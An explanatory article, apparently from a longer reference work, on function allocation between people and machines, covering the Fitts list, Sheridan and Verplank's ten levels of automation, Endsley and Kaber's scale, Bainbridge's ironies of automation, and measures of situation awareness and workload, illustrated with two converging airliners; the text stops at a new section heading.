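# Levels of automation: frameworks for dividing work between people and machines, and the search for the best division

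## The problem of dividing work between people and machines

Function allocation is the part of design that involves deciding which parts of a job a person will do and which a machine will do. It matters wherever a machine could do some of the work but cannot safely do all of it. Examples include cockpits, power stations, hospitals, cars and, more recently, software that acts on a user's behalf. Psychologists and engineers have studied function allocation since at least 1951, when the first lists of what people and machines each do better appeared. A ten-step scale from fully manual to fully automatic work followed in 1978. Each step on such a scale is called a level of automation. Much of the later research tries to find the best level, or argues that a scale is the wrong tool for finding the best division of work.

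### Two aircraft on converging paths

Suppose two airliners are flying level at 24,000 feet, one northbound and one eastbound, each covering 7 miles a minute. The northbound aircraft is 70 miles from the point where their tracks cross, and the eastbound one is 73 miles from it. *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in a Passive Air Traffic Control Task* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1997) describes the American rules, which require aircraft on instrument flights below 29,000 feet to stay 5 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If nobody acts, these two will come within 5 miles of each other in about nine and three-quarter minutes, and half a minute later they will be about 2 miles apart.

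Preventing this takes four steps. The first is noticing the two aircraft and their heights, speeds and headings. The second is working out that they will pass too close. The third is choosing a manoeuvre, such as a descent to 23,000 feet for the eastbound aircraft, and the fourth is issuing the instruction to the pilot. Real controllers don't always follow these steps in order. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) points out that a controller who knows the right action from experience may skip the planning, and that an understanding of the traffic also guides where the controller looks next. Still, the four steps are enough to show how differently a designer could divide the job between the controller and a computer.

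| Step | Alerting design | Proposing design | Controlling design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the aircraft | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Working out the conflict | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Choosing a manoeuvre | Controller | Computer proposes, controller accepts or refuses | Computer |
| Issuing it | Controller | Controller | Computer, while the controller watches and can step in |

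Each row of the table is a stage of automation, meaning the part of the task that the machine takes over. The level of automation is how much the machine does within that stage. In choosing a manoeuvre, for instance, the computer might list every safe option, recommend one, or act unless the controller vetoes it within a few seconds. Degree of automation combines stage and level. As the psychologist Christopher Wickens uses the term in Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues' *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (2013), a higher level or a later stage counts as more automation. By that ordering, the controlling design has the highest degree of the three and the alerting design the lowest. Some designs cannot be ranked this way, such as a computer that detects conflicts alone and one that leaves detection to the controller but lists possible manoeuvres.

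In the controlling design, the controller's work is supervisory control, which means instructing and monitoring a machine that carries out the detailed actions. None of the three designs has to stay fixed. With adaptive automation, the computer's share of the work changes during operation, so it might issue instructions itself when the sector fills up and hand that task back when traffic thins. A computer might also handle ordinary crossings alone but pass a pair of aircraft to the controller when its own prediction looks doubtful. In research on machine-learning models, deciding to pass a case to a person instead of answering it is called deferral.

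### What the best division could mean

People want automation for several reasons at once. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists safety, efficiency (which can mean flexibility, lower costs or fewer staff), the wish to support the controller, and simply the availability of the technology. These reasons do not all favor the same column of the table.

The controlling design is much faster, since a computer can calculate the closest approach and send a message before a controller has finished speaking on the radio. It probably also costs less, if one controller can then watch a larger area of sky. It is less clear which design is more accurate. The computer may misjudge aircraft that stray from their flight plans, while the controller may overlook conflicts when busy. The proposing design might then catch more mistakes than either would alone, a result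 known as complementarity.

That depends on the controller really checking the proposals, which takes effort. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, cites an experiment in which computer aid made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions, and checking the computer added to their workload, the mental effort that a task demands. The lowest workload isn't always best either, because a controller with almost nothing to do may stop paying attention.

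Suppose the computer stops detecting conflicts and gives no warning. In the alerting design, the controller has chosen and spoken every instruction that morning and has a fair idea of where each aircraft is going, whereas in the controlling design the controller may not have spoken to a pilot for hours. A designer who cares most about handling this kind of failure will lean towards the alerting design, as will one who wants controllers to still be able to do the job in ten years. *Flight to the Future*, from the National Academies Press, treats some degree of system failure as inevitable, however good the engineering and testing, so designers can't avoid the choice by building a computer that never fails.

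Researchers therefore measure two kinds of performance. Routine performance is how well the person and machine do together while the automation works as intended. Return-to-manual performance is how well the person does the task by hand after the automation has stopped working. The claim that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but worsens return-to-manual performance is called the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

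The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has tried to write both scores into its rules. *Automation*, a chapter of the FAA's 2003 design standard, allows designers to automate a function only if this improves system performance without reducing human involvement, situation awareness or human performance. Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will come next. Read strictly, the rule would forbid the controlling design, which inherently reduces human involvement. Yet the chapter also calls for a balance between efficiency and people's ability to recover from a failure, which implies that the two can conflict.

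### Why a person who only monitors takes over badly

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, where automatic equipment runs the process and an operator stands by for trouble. She observed that the designer may see the operator as unreliable and want to remove them, but still leaves the operator every task the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the equipment and taking over when it goes wrong, and she argued that the arrangement itself makes people bad at both.

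Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may have lost this skill. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

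The operator also needs time to build a current picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. The two aircraft in the example lose separation in less than ten minutes. The plant figure may not apply exactly to controllers, who regularly take over a sector after a briefing from the colleague they relieve, but a controller whose computer has just failed gets no briefing. The failure is also likely to come when something unusual is going on and the person needs more skill and less workload than on an average day.

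Monitoring an automated process is also hard. Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments from around 1950, which showed that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Good automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can.

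Bainbridge's deepest objection is that monitoring a computer is "an impossible task" if the computer is used because it makes decisions faster and better than a person can. One pair of aircraft is easy to judge by eye, but twenty aircraft make 190 pairs, and a person cannot tell in real time whether the computer is judging them correctly.

She suggested some remedies. Where stopping is cheap and simple, the system can shut itself down, but an aircraft in the air cannot do this. Operators could take manual control for a short period in every shift or practise on a simulator, although a simulator cannot prepare them for a fault that nobody has foreseen. Her last irony is that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators almost never have to step in and so get the least practice.

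*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on other people's studies rather than a new experiment. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisits the argument through case studies and concludes that the ironies remain, although the technology has become faster and more reliable.

### Measuring what the person knows and how hard the work is

To test Bainbridge's argument, researchers need to measure what the operator knows about the situation. Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness has three levels, which the example illustrates. At the first level, the controller perceives two aircraft at 24,000 feet and their speeds and headings. At the second, the controller understands what this means for the job, which is that the aircraft are on crossing tracks at the same height. At the third, the controller projects that they will pass about 2 miles apart.

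Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure situation awareness. The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the screens, asks questions and compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. Endsley and Rodgers adapted it for 20 working air traffic controllers in Atlanta, who watched re-creations of 14 real incidents in which aircraft had come too close together. At each freeze, the controllers received a sector map with no aircraft on it. They marked every aircraft they could remember and gave its call sign, altitude, speed and heading. They then named the pairs that had lost separation or would lose it on their present courses.

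One complaint about SAGAT is that it tests memory. Controllers don't need to memorise a call sign that is always on the screen if they know where to look. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic Controllers*, compared SAGAT with SPAM (situation-present assessment method), which leaves the screen visible and times answers to questions such as whether two named flights will be traffic for each other. Controllers who did well on questions about the future left fewer control actions undone at the end of a session, while those who did well on questions about the present left more. The study had only twelve participants and used a lenient statistical threshold, so this is at most a hint that a single score for situation awareness can combine measures that relate to performance in opposite ways.

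For workload the usual instrument is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, drew on ratings of ten factors from 16 experiments, and the finished version has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, the person's own performance, effort and frustration. In the computerised procedure that NASA published, the person rates each scale on a line with 20 intervals, which the program turns into a number from 0 to 100. The person also sees all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a scale wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight, and the overall score is

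workload = (sum of each weight × its rating) ÷ 15.

Suppose a controller rates mental demand 60, time pressure 40, effort 50, frustration 30, performance 20 and physical demand 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The weighted score is 690 ÷ 15 = 46, while a plain average of the six ratings is 35. Many researchers use the plain average because it is simpler. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) found 29 studies that compared the two versions, and neither was consistently better. Hart also thought researchers were still a long way from a useful general "redline", a score above which workload is too high, although a meta-analysis of the hundreds of existing studies might give them enough information to set one. Without a redline, designers can use the index to show that one design feels harder than another, but not to determine how much workload is too much.

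Another approach is to give the person a secondary task, such as pressing a key whenever a light comes on. If the responses slow or stop, the main task has probably used up the person's spare attention. This method does not rely on opinion, but the extra task can interfere with the main one.

Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, used both kinds of measure in a setting close to the running example. Controllers from several American centres worked four simulated sessions with moderate or heavy traffic, which they actively controlled in some sessions and only monitored in others. Monitoring lowered their workload but also slowed their answers to questions about the situation. Heavier traffic sharply reduced their situation awareness when they were monitoring, but not when they were in control. The controllers themselves noticed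 no difference in their awareness between controlling and monitoring. This is worrying because people who do not know they have lost awareness have no reason to rebuild it.

The sessions lasted only thirty minutes, about as long as Bainbridge thought people could sustain attention. Longer sessions might produce worse results and a smaller reduction in workload. Hart notes that people can rate an apparently undemanding watch as very hard work because it is so boring.

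Nothing broke in those sessions, but in an experiment reported by General Aviation News (2009), Arathi Sethumadhavan trained 72 people on a simple air traffic simulator with four levels of automation and then made the automation fail. Those who had used more automation were worse at detecting collisions. They had learned the task for the experiment, so the result cannot reflect the slow decay of professional skill. It fits better with two quicker causes that Wickens describes: people rely too much on the machine, and they remember actions less well when they did not come up with them. Wickens does not think the loss is inevitable, and suggests that clearer displays and training for unexpected events might protect against it.

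### Describing, predicting and choosing

Researchers have asked how to describe a division of work, what will happen under it, and which division a designer should choose. These three questions about function allocation are easy to confuse. The table above describes three designs, but nobody could have predicted Willems and Truitt's results from it. The reason, given in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), is that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A designer therefore cannot assume that the controller will do the remaining work as before.

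Even a perfect prediction would not settle the choice, because someone must still decide how much safety in a failure to trade for speed. Parasuraman and colleagues nevertheless offered their model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. The FAA chapter has simpler rules. Under one, automation should go no further than suggesting an action when uncertainty and risk are high. For the two aircraft, this would permit the proposing design and exclude the controlling one. Under another, designers should automate only the functions that machines perform well and leave people the ones they perform better. The field began with that idea, which is much older than the standard.

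## 1951 to 1977: lists of what people and machines do better

In June 1950, ten psychologists began planning research for the next generation of American air traffic control. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University led the group. The Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning the new equipment, paid for the work. The psychologists visited control centres, surveyed sixty controllers and wrote a first draft in ten days that August.

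Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), describes four systems the country might build. One would be fully automatic, with no operators. Another would also run automatically, but people would monitor it. In a third, machines would do most of the work and people would keep certain critical functions. In the last, people would still make the decisions, helped by better computers and displays. To choose among these, the group wanted to know what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people.

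### The eleven statements

The answer was a list of eleven abilities, now known as the Fitts list. The table paraphrases each one, with a reason or example from the report.

| Ability | Who was ahead in 1951 | Reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | People | The eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night |
| Perceiving patterns | People | Drivers recognise their own cars in any light and from any angle |
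| Improvising and using flexible procedures | People | A machine tries only the kinds of solution its designer planned for |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | People | A controller in an emergency can draw on similar cases, even ones heard about secondhand |
| Reasoning inductively | People | Scientists form new principles from masses of data, as Einstein did |
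| Exercising judgement | People | Some situations do not fit any preset procedure |
| Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely | Machines | Disoriented pilots took about a second and a half to begin levelling an aircraft |
| Doing repetitive, routine tasks | Machines | Machines make fewer errors and do not get bored |
| Storing information briefly, then erasing it | Machines | People have trouble clearing their memory for the next task |
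| Reasoning deductively, including computation | Machines | A computer can check every deduction from a set of assumptions |
| Doing many things at once | Machines | A person can work effectively on only one hard problem at a time |

Many readers took a rule from this list. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) describes the literal form of this rule as automating whatever machines do better and giving everything else to people. From 1970 the approach was also nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

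Fitts and colleagues were more cautious, comparing people only with "present-day machines" and warning that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. They called some of their answers little better than informed opinion. Their first research recommendation was to measure how well people and machines perform particular control tasks, so that designers could compare them.

They also named several considerations missing from the list, including cost, training and skills. They thought that for any fixed budget there is probably one combination of people and machines that works best, and that it need not give every task to the better performer. Many control centres had new flight-tracking boards arranged so that assistants could not see what the controller was doing, so the assistants had stopped learning the job by watching. A pilot who routinely uses automatic landing equipment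 may likewise lose the ability to land by hand. They added that automatic equipment does not remove human error entirely, because people still have to maintain and calibrate it.

The group's firmest advice was about monitoring, which is not among the eleven abilities. More than thirty years before Bainbridge's paper, they argued that people are poor monitors and that engineers should consider having machines monitor people instead. Equipment could, for example, make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of airspace. On the railways, people already moved the traffic along while automatic devices guarded against collisions. But Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, wrote in the foreword that readers might question this view and that experiments could settle it. The group itself conceded that people monitored electrical substations.

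### Applying the list to the two aircraft

For the two airliners converging at 24,000 feet, working out whether they will pass too close is computation, so under the list it clearly belongs to the computer. Noticing them probably does too, but this is less clear, because people were better at perceiving patterns and machines at following many things at once. The eye's sensitivity to faint light doesn't help with aircraft 70 miles from the crossing point. Radar detects them, and the 1951 report acknowledged that instruments can respond to wavelengths that people cannot sense.

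Whether the computer or the controller is better suited to choosing a manoeuvre depends on the conditions. In clear weather with little other traffic, a computer can deduce which changes of height or heading are safe. If a thunderstorm is in the way and one pilot is short of fuel, the choice calls for judgement, which the list assigns to the controller. Issuing the instruction is routine, so it goes back to the computer. Followed literally, the list produces a design in which the computer finds the conflict, the controller decides what to do and the computer sends the message. This differs from all three designs compared earlier. The rule could not produce the proposing design, where the two share the choice, because it assigns each function to one or the other.

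The list is also little help when both the controller and the computer can do a task well enough. A computer can send an instruction in a fraction of a second and a controller needs several seconds, but the difference hardly matters when almost ten minutes are available. The list doesn't help when neither does a task well, either. If neither can tell whether the eastbound pilot will turn to avoid a growing storm, the rule would still give the prediction to whichever is more accurate, when it may be more sensible to keep the aircraft further apart so that no prediction is needed.

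The rule also does not account for a controller's limited attention, because it compares performance one task at a time. If a controller is slightly better than the computer at both finding and resolving conflicts, the rule leaves both jobs with the controller. In a busy sector, it might be safer to let the computer find the conflicts, even though it is slightly worse at this, so that the controller has time to resolve them properly.

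Splitting a job creates extra work. When a computer finds a conflict, the controller still has to look at the heights, headings and surrounding traffic before choosing a manoeuvre, which repeats some of the computer's work. Fitts and colleagues recognised this kind of problem elsewhere in the same chapter. They advised making decisions close to the source of the information, to avoid long chains of communication, but did not work this into the list.

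An experiment on a different task gives an idea of how much the drawbacks can matter. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) had 26 people use a tool mounted on a robot arm to rub patches of simulated damage off a screen. Pressing on a clean area created new damage. Each person tried all four ways of dividing the work: doing everything by hand, steering the tool while the robot pressed down, pressing down while the robot steered, and supervising a robot that did both.

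| Who steers | Who presses | Median time (seconds) | Median new damage (points) | Mean usefulness rating (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 110 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Person | Robot | 113 | 21 | 1.04 |
| Robot | Person | 109 | 12,368 | −0.01 |
| Robot | Robot | 91 | 5,269 | 0.66 |

By the researchers' reading of the list, a person should steer and a robot should press. This split was clearly better than the reverse, causing less damage and less frustration. But neither split was faster or caused less damage than working entirely by hand. The main benefit of the recommended split was that people found it less tiring and more useful. The robot was fastest when it did everything, partly because Mol and colleagues tuned it to work near the limit of what a person could physically do. They also programmed it to make occasional mistakes for the supervisor to catch. In this task, a designer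 could have used the list to choose the better of the two splits, but not to decide whether sharing the work was worthwhile.

### Jordan's paradox and Price's missing data

Nehemiah Jordan made a more basic objection in 1963. Jordan accepted the facts in such lists but thought it was a mistake to compare people with machines at all. To make the comparison, a designer must describe what the person does in the terms used for machines. If the description is exact enough, an engineer can use it to build a machine that does the same thing, and eventually one that does it better. Designers who rely on such comparisons will therefore end up trying to "design the man out of the system", in Jordan's words, quoted by de Winter and Dodou. Jordan preferred to treat people and machines as complementary: people are flexible but inconsistent, and machines are consistent but inflexible. Dekker and Woods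 later went further and rejected function allocation altogether.

Fitts had already reached a similar conclusion. In 1962 he wrote that anyone who understood how a person performs a function would have a mathematical model of it, and could presumably build a device that worked the same way. He said he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

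Jordan was too quick to infer that if we can measure how well a task is done, we know how to build a machine to do it. A psychologist in 1963 could have fairly compared a person with a machine by counting how many faces each recognised out of a hundred, but the scores would not have shown anyone how to build a better machine. Machine learning has since closed much of this gap. A developer who has a way to score the task and enough examples can often train a model to do it without anybody describing how people do it. Jordan's argument is therefore stronger today than when it was published. It still does not follow that the person should be replaced, because the machine may cost too much, or people may want a human being to be responsible for the result.

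H. E. Price raised a more practical objection in 1985. Even designers who accept comparisons between people and machines need data on how well each performs the task, and Price found that the data did not exist. Fitts and colleagues had asked for this research in 1951.

Scores that compare people with machines are hard to supply because a machine's score is out of date as soon as a better machine appears, and a person's score depends on training, the display and whatever else the person is doing at the time. The robot experiment needed 26 people and four conditions to compare the possible divisions of one simple task, and a faster robot might change the result. Some general facts, such as the limits of human reaction time, carry over from one system to another, but they are rarely enough to decide a close case.

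### The list as a theory

De Winter and Dodou, engineers at Delft University of Technology, defend the list by giving it a different purpose. They treat it as a scientific theory that explains which functions engineers have automated, and not as a method for deciding what to automate next. They then judge it by six criteria borrowed from cognitive science:

- **Plausibility.** The central assumption is that engineers automate a function when a machine surpasses people at it, and otherwise have no reason to.
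- **Explanatory adequacy.** The statements do not contradict one another and rest on what psychologists knew about attention, fatigue and memory.
- **Interpretability.** Anyone can understand them.
- **Simplicity.** There are no equations or interacting parts.
- **Descriptive adequacy.** In real systems, machines mostly do the routine work while people diagnose and plan.
- **Generalisability.** The list covers both physical and mental work, and they argue that much of it still held sixty years later.

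They concede that the list leaves out motivation, job satisfaction, individual differences and much else. They answer that a theory has to leave things out, and that the more detailed models that followed often apply only to narrow cases. They cite a queueing model that timed messages to drivers using the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road, and doubt that its calculations would hold outside the laboratory.

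This explanation of why people still cite the list is reasonable, but it only partly answers the two objections. De Winter and Dodou answer Jordan by pointing out that the list includes human abilities, such as inductive reasoning, that nobody can describe in mechanical terms, so it still leaves a role for people. But they also note that machine learning has brought inductive reasoning to computers. If people have a role only because of what machines cannot yet do, that role will shrink as machines improve, as Jordan predicted.

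The reply to Price is better, within limits. A theory that only ranks people and machines does not need exact error rates, and nobody needs an experiment to know that computers are faster at arithmetic. But a designer choosing between the alerting and proposing designs does need numbers, and the defence makes no attempt to provide them.

The theory is also hard to test. The eleven statements are definite, and some are now false. The general rule that engineers automate what machines do better has lasted longer, but only because "better" can be redefined as technology changes. If researchers decide which functions machines do better by looking at what engineers have automated, no evidence could count against the rule.

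### How much of the human column is left

De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, surveyed 249 engineering students and 2,948 people recruited online from 103 countries about the list's eleven statements. The respondents judged that machines were now ahead at detection, perception and long-term memory, which made up half of the abilities that the 1951 report had said people were better at. The survey measured opinion rather than performance, and respondents may have understood "memory" differently depending on whether they were thinking of a search engine or an experienced controller. However, De Winter and Dodou had already noted that computers could outperform people at recognising faces and reading lips under some conditions.

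The other three human advantages were improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgement. Machine learning is a kind of induction, since a model derives general rules from many examples. Forming a new physical theory, as Einstein did, is a much higher standard, and very few controllers meet it either. The report illustrated human flexibility with the number of different ways its authors could have written the same paragraph. A language model can now also write many versions of a paragraph.

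Judgement is harder to score, but *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that some of the most advanced models have matched or exceeded human scores on particular kinds of task. Its comparisons include experts' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMMU, which tests college-level subjects using text and images. The report also finds that these systems are still not stable or reliable enough in complex real-world work.

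That weakness is almost the reverse of what the 1951 group expected. They thought of machines as dependable and rigid, and of people as adaptable and prone to error. A language model is adaptable but can fail unpredictably, so it does not fit neatly in either column. A conventional program that calculates closest approaches still fits the old description of a machine. For the two aircraft, a designer might now choose between these two very different kinds of program, and the case for leaving the manoeuvre to the controller would depend on how often each program gets it wrong.

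## 1978 to 2000: a ten-step scale and the search for its best step

The Fitts list does not cover designs in which a person and a computer share a function. The best-known scale of such designs came from research on underwater robots. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) presented it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people could operate vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed from a distance. The scale was one table in a 188-page report that also dealt with sensors, control stations and programming languages.

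### Why the scale came from the seabed

A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and moving parts that a person controls remotely. In the 1970s, the other ways of working underwater all had serious drawbacks. Divers were close to the limits of depth, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. A crewed submersible needs a pressure hull and life support, which make it much more expensive than an uncrewed version. A fully independent robot would have avoided both problems, but many underwater jobs differ each time, and nobody knew how to build one that could cope with the variation.

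Controlling a remote arm by hand was also difficult. Cameras showed little in murky water, and the arms were slower and clumsier than human hands. A vehicle without a cable usually has to communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1.5 kilometres a second. If the vehicle is 3 kilometres away, the operator waits at least four seconds to see the result of a command. The Naval Ocean Systems Center, a US Navy laboratory, was developing an arm for a free-swimming submersible. According to its report on the project, the Office of Naval Research was sponsoring Sheridan's research at MIT.

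Supervisory control got around these difficulties by letting a computer handle short stretches of the work between the operator's instructions. T. L. Brooks, a thesis student in the MIT laboratory, was developing one such system, called SUPERMAN. To teach it to unscrew a nut, the operator moved the arm onto the nut, pressed a button to record the position, set the strength of the grip, and recorded a second position with the gripper turned by 180 degrees. The operator then added a small outward pull and a test. If the arm met more than a set amount of resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go and repeated the turn. Otherwise, the nut was free and the program ended. With a second short program for dropping the nut into a box, the operator could do the whole job by pressing one button.

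The operator could take over at any time by pulling on the hand controller. But the arm had usually moved by then while the controller stayed still, and the operator could not continue until their positions matched again. Bainbridge later described a mental version of this mismatch, in which a person's picture of the process is out of date.

The operator decided that the nut should come off and how hard to grip it, and the computer determined how many turns were needed. Engineers who wanted to compare such systems needed terms for arrangements between manual and automatic control.

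### The ten levels

Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reprints the version of the scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, with one line for each level. The table below applies this version to the two airliners converging at 24,000 feet.

| Level | What the computer does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Thinks of possible manoeuvres, chooses one and issues it |
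| 2 | Lists all the manoeuvres that would keep the aircraft apart | Chooses one and issues it |
| 3 | Narrows the list to two or three | Chooses one and issues it |
| 4 | Recommends one, such as a descent to 23,000 feet for the eastbound aircraft | Issues it or does something else |
| 5 | Recommends the descent, and sends the instruction if the controller approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Announces the descent, and sends the instruction after, say, 30 seconds | Can cancel it within the 30 seconds |
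| 7 | Sends the instruction, then always informs the controller | Learns about it afterwards |
| 8 | Sends the instruction, and informs the controller only on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Sends the instruction, and informs the controller only if the computer decides to | May never hear about it |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the controller | Has no part in it |

At level 2, the computer takes over generating options. At higher levels, it gradually takes over the choice as well. A controller at level 3 still chooses, but may miss a good manoeuvre that the computer has left off the list. At level 5, the computer also issues the instruction, which saves the controller a radio call.

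Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens if the controller does nothing. If the controller is busy with another problem, the aircraft stay on converging tracks at level 5, while at level 6 the descent goes ahead unchecked. Which is safer depends on whether the computer's manoeuvres are wrong more often than controllers are too busy to respond, and on how long the controller has to object. Each aircraft covers three and a half miles in 30 seconds. With almost ten minutes available, a designer could easily allow more than that, but not if the computer had found the conflict a minute before it happened.

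From level 7 upwards the controller has no veto, and the levels differ mainly in what the computer tells the controller, which can matter as much as the veto. Suppose the computer sends the eastbound aircraft down to 23,000 feet at level 8 and the controller doesn't ask about it. A few minutes later the controller may clear a third aircraft to the same height and create a new conflict.

On this scale, the proposing design from the earlier comparison is at level 4. The controlling design is at about level 7, since the controller watches and can step in. The alerting design is at level 1, even though its computer detects the aircraft and calculates that they will pass too close, because the scale covers only choosing an action and carrying it out, not detecting a problem. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed this in 2000 by dividing the task into four stages, each with its own level.

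Shortening each level to one line also removed the step-by-step exchange between person and computer. For every level, the 1978 table listed the person's actions in one column and the computer's in another. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, list the verbs Sheridan and Verplank used to build it: "gets", "selects", "approves", "starts" and "tells". At level 5, for instance, the computer gets the options and selects one, the person approves it, and the computer starts the action. A designer can see from such a sequence where one party has to wait for the other, and what information has to pass between them at each point. With the one-line version, the designer has to work this out.

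The bottom of the scale changed too. PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, gives an older wording of level 1, in which the machine performs the actual operation and the person does the rest of the task. This makes sense on the seabed, where the operator can't reach the equipment. In the 2000 version of level 1, the computer gives no help.

### What the numbers leave out

The levels are in order, but the distances between them are not equal. The step from 4 to 5 saves a few seconds of talking, while the step from 6 to 7 removes the controller's last chance to stop a mistake. Arithmetic with the level numbers therefore means very little. A computer that works at level 2 for half of its tasks and level 10 for the other half averages 6, but it never gives anyone the time to veto an action that level 6 provides.

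Sheridan and Verplank's scale also gives designers no rule for choosing the best level for a particular job. In a later statement for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), Sheridan divided supervision into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. He added that the proper role for the person in each context was still difficult to work out.

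### A rival scale with four functions

Mica Endsley and David Kaber thought the best level would often be somewhere in the middle. They objected to the common practice of giving the computer everything it could do and leaving the operator the rest. This puts people "out of the loop", meaning they no longer take a direct part in controlling the system. Kaber and Endsley cite a Boeing 747 that was losing power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated with the rudder, so the pilots did not notice until it no longer could, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before they recovered it. Endsley and Kaber reasoned that operators who keep doing some of the work will stay aware of the system and keep their skills, while the computer can still help.

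To test this, they needed a scale that applied to more than one kind of job. They took four functions common to air traffic control, flying, manufacturing and teleoperation: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They then assigned each function to the person, the computer or both.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
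| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
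| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

In the example of the two aircraft, batch processing means that the controller decides on several instructions in advance and the computer sends them in turn. In a rigid system, the controller has to pick a manoeuvre from the computer's list and cannot add to it. With automated decision making, the controller can suggest a manoeuvre, but the computer chooses.

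This scale shows who does what in more detail than Sheridan and Verplank's, but its levels are less clearly ordered by amount of automation. Four functions with three possible assignments each make 81 combinations, of which the scale includes ten. Three of its nine steps increase the computer's role in one function and reduce it in another. From level 3 to level 4, the computer starts helping to generate options, but the person takes back part of the implementing. From level 6 to level 7, the computer takes over all of the generating, but the person takes back all of the selecting. From level 7 to level 8, the computer takes over all of the selecting, but the person takes back part of the generating. Whether these steps add automation depends on which function matters more. A finding that performance peaks at level 6 or 7 therefore doesn't show that a medium amount of automation is best,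 because the peak might come from a particular way of splitting one function.

The four functions also have a gap. Monitoring means scanning displays to see the state of the system, but working out that two aircraft will pass too close takes separate reasoning, which is not listed as its own function.

### A navigator and an expert system

The first of three experiments that bear on the question came before this scale. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. The experiment had five conditions, which Gawron describes:

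- **Manual:** the person decided and acted without help.
- **Decision support:** the system made a suggestion, and the person decided and acted.
- **Consensual AI:** the system decided and acted if the person agreed.
- **Monitored AI:** the system decided and acted unless the person vetoed it.
- **Full automation:** the system decided and acted alone.

Apart from the manual condition, these correspond roughly to levels 4, 5, 6 and 10 on the one-line version of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

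The expert system then failed and the participants had to make the decisions themselves. Those with poor situation awareness took longer to decide. The loss of awareness depended largely on how much control people had kept. In Gawron's redrawing of one result, the percentage of correct responses was highest under manual control and lowest under full automation.

Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a change from active to passive thinking. Someone who only watches a system choose a route can follow along without comparing the options, as they would have to if they were choosing. The participants still perceived the basic facts about as well as before, but they understood less of what the facts meant. This would explain why people find it hard to notice the loss in themselves. An air traffic controller, for example, might be able to read out the height of every aircraft on the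 screen without realising that two of them were going to conflict.

The experiment supports part of Endsley and Kaber's claim, because people who kept some control were better prepared to take over after the failure than people who had none. But people who had already been working by hand were the best prepared. An intermediate level can therefore be best overall only if the automation brings some benefit while it is working, and the results after the failure cannot show how large that benefit is.

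### Boxes moving towards the centre of a screen

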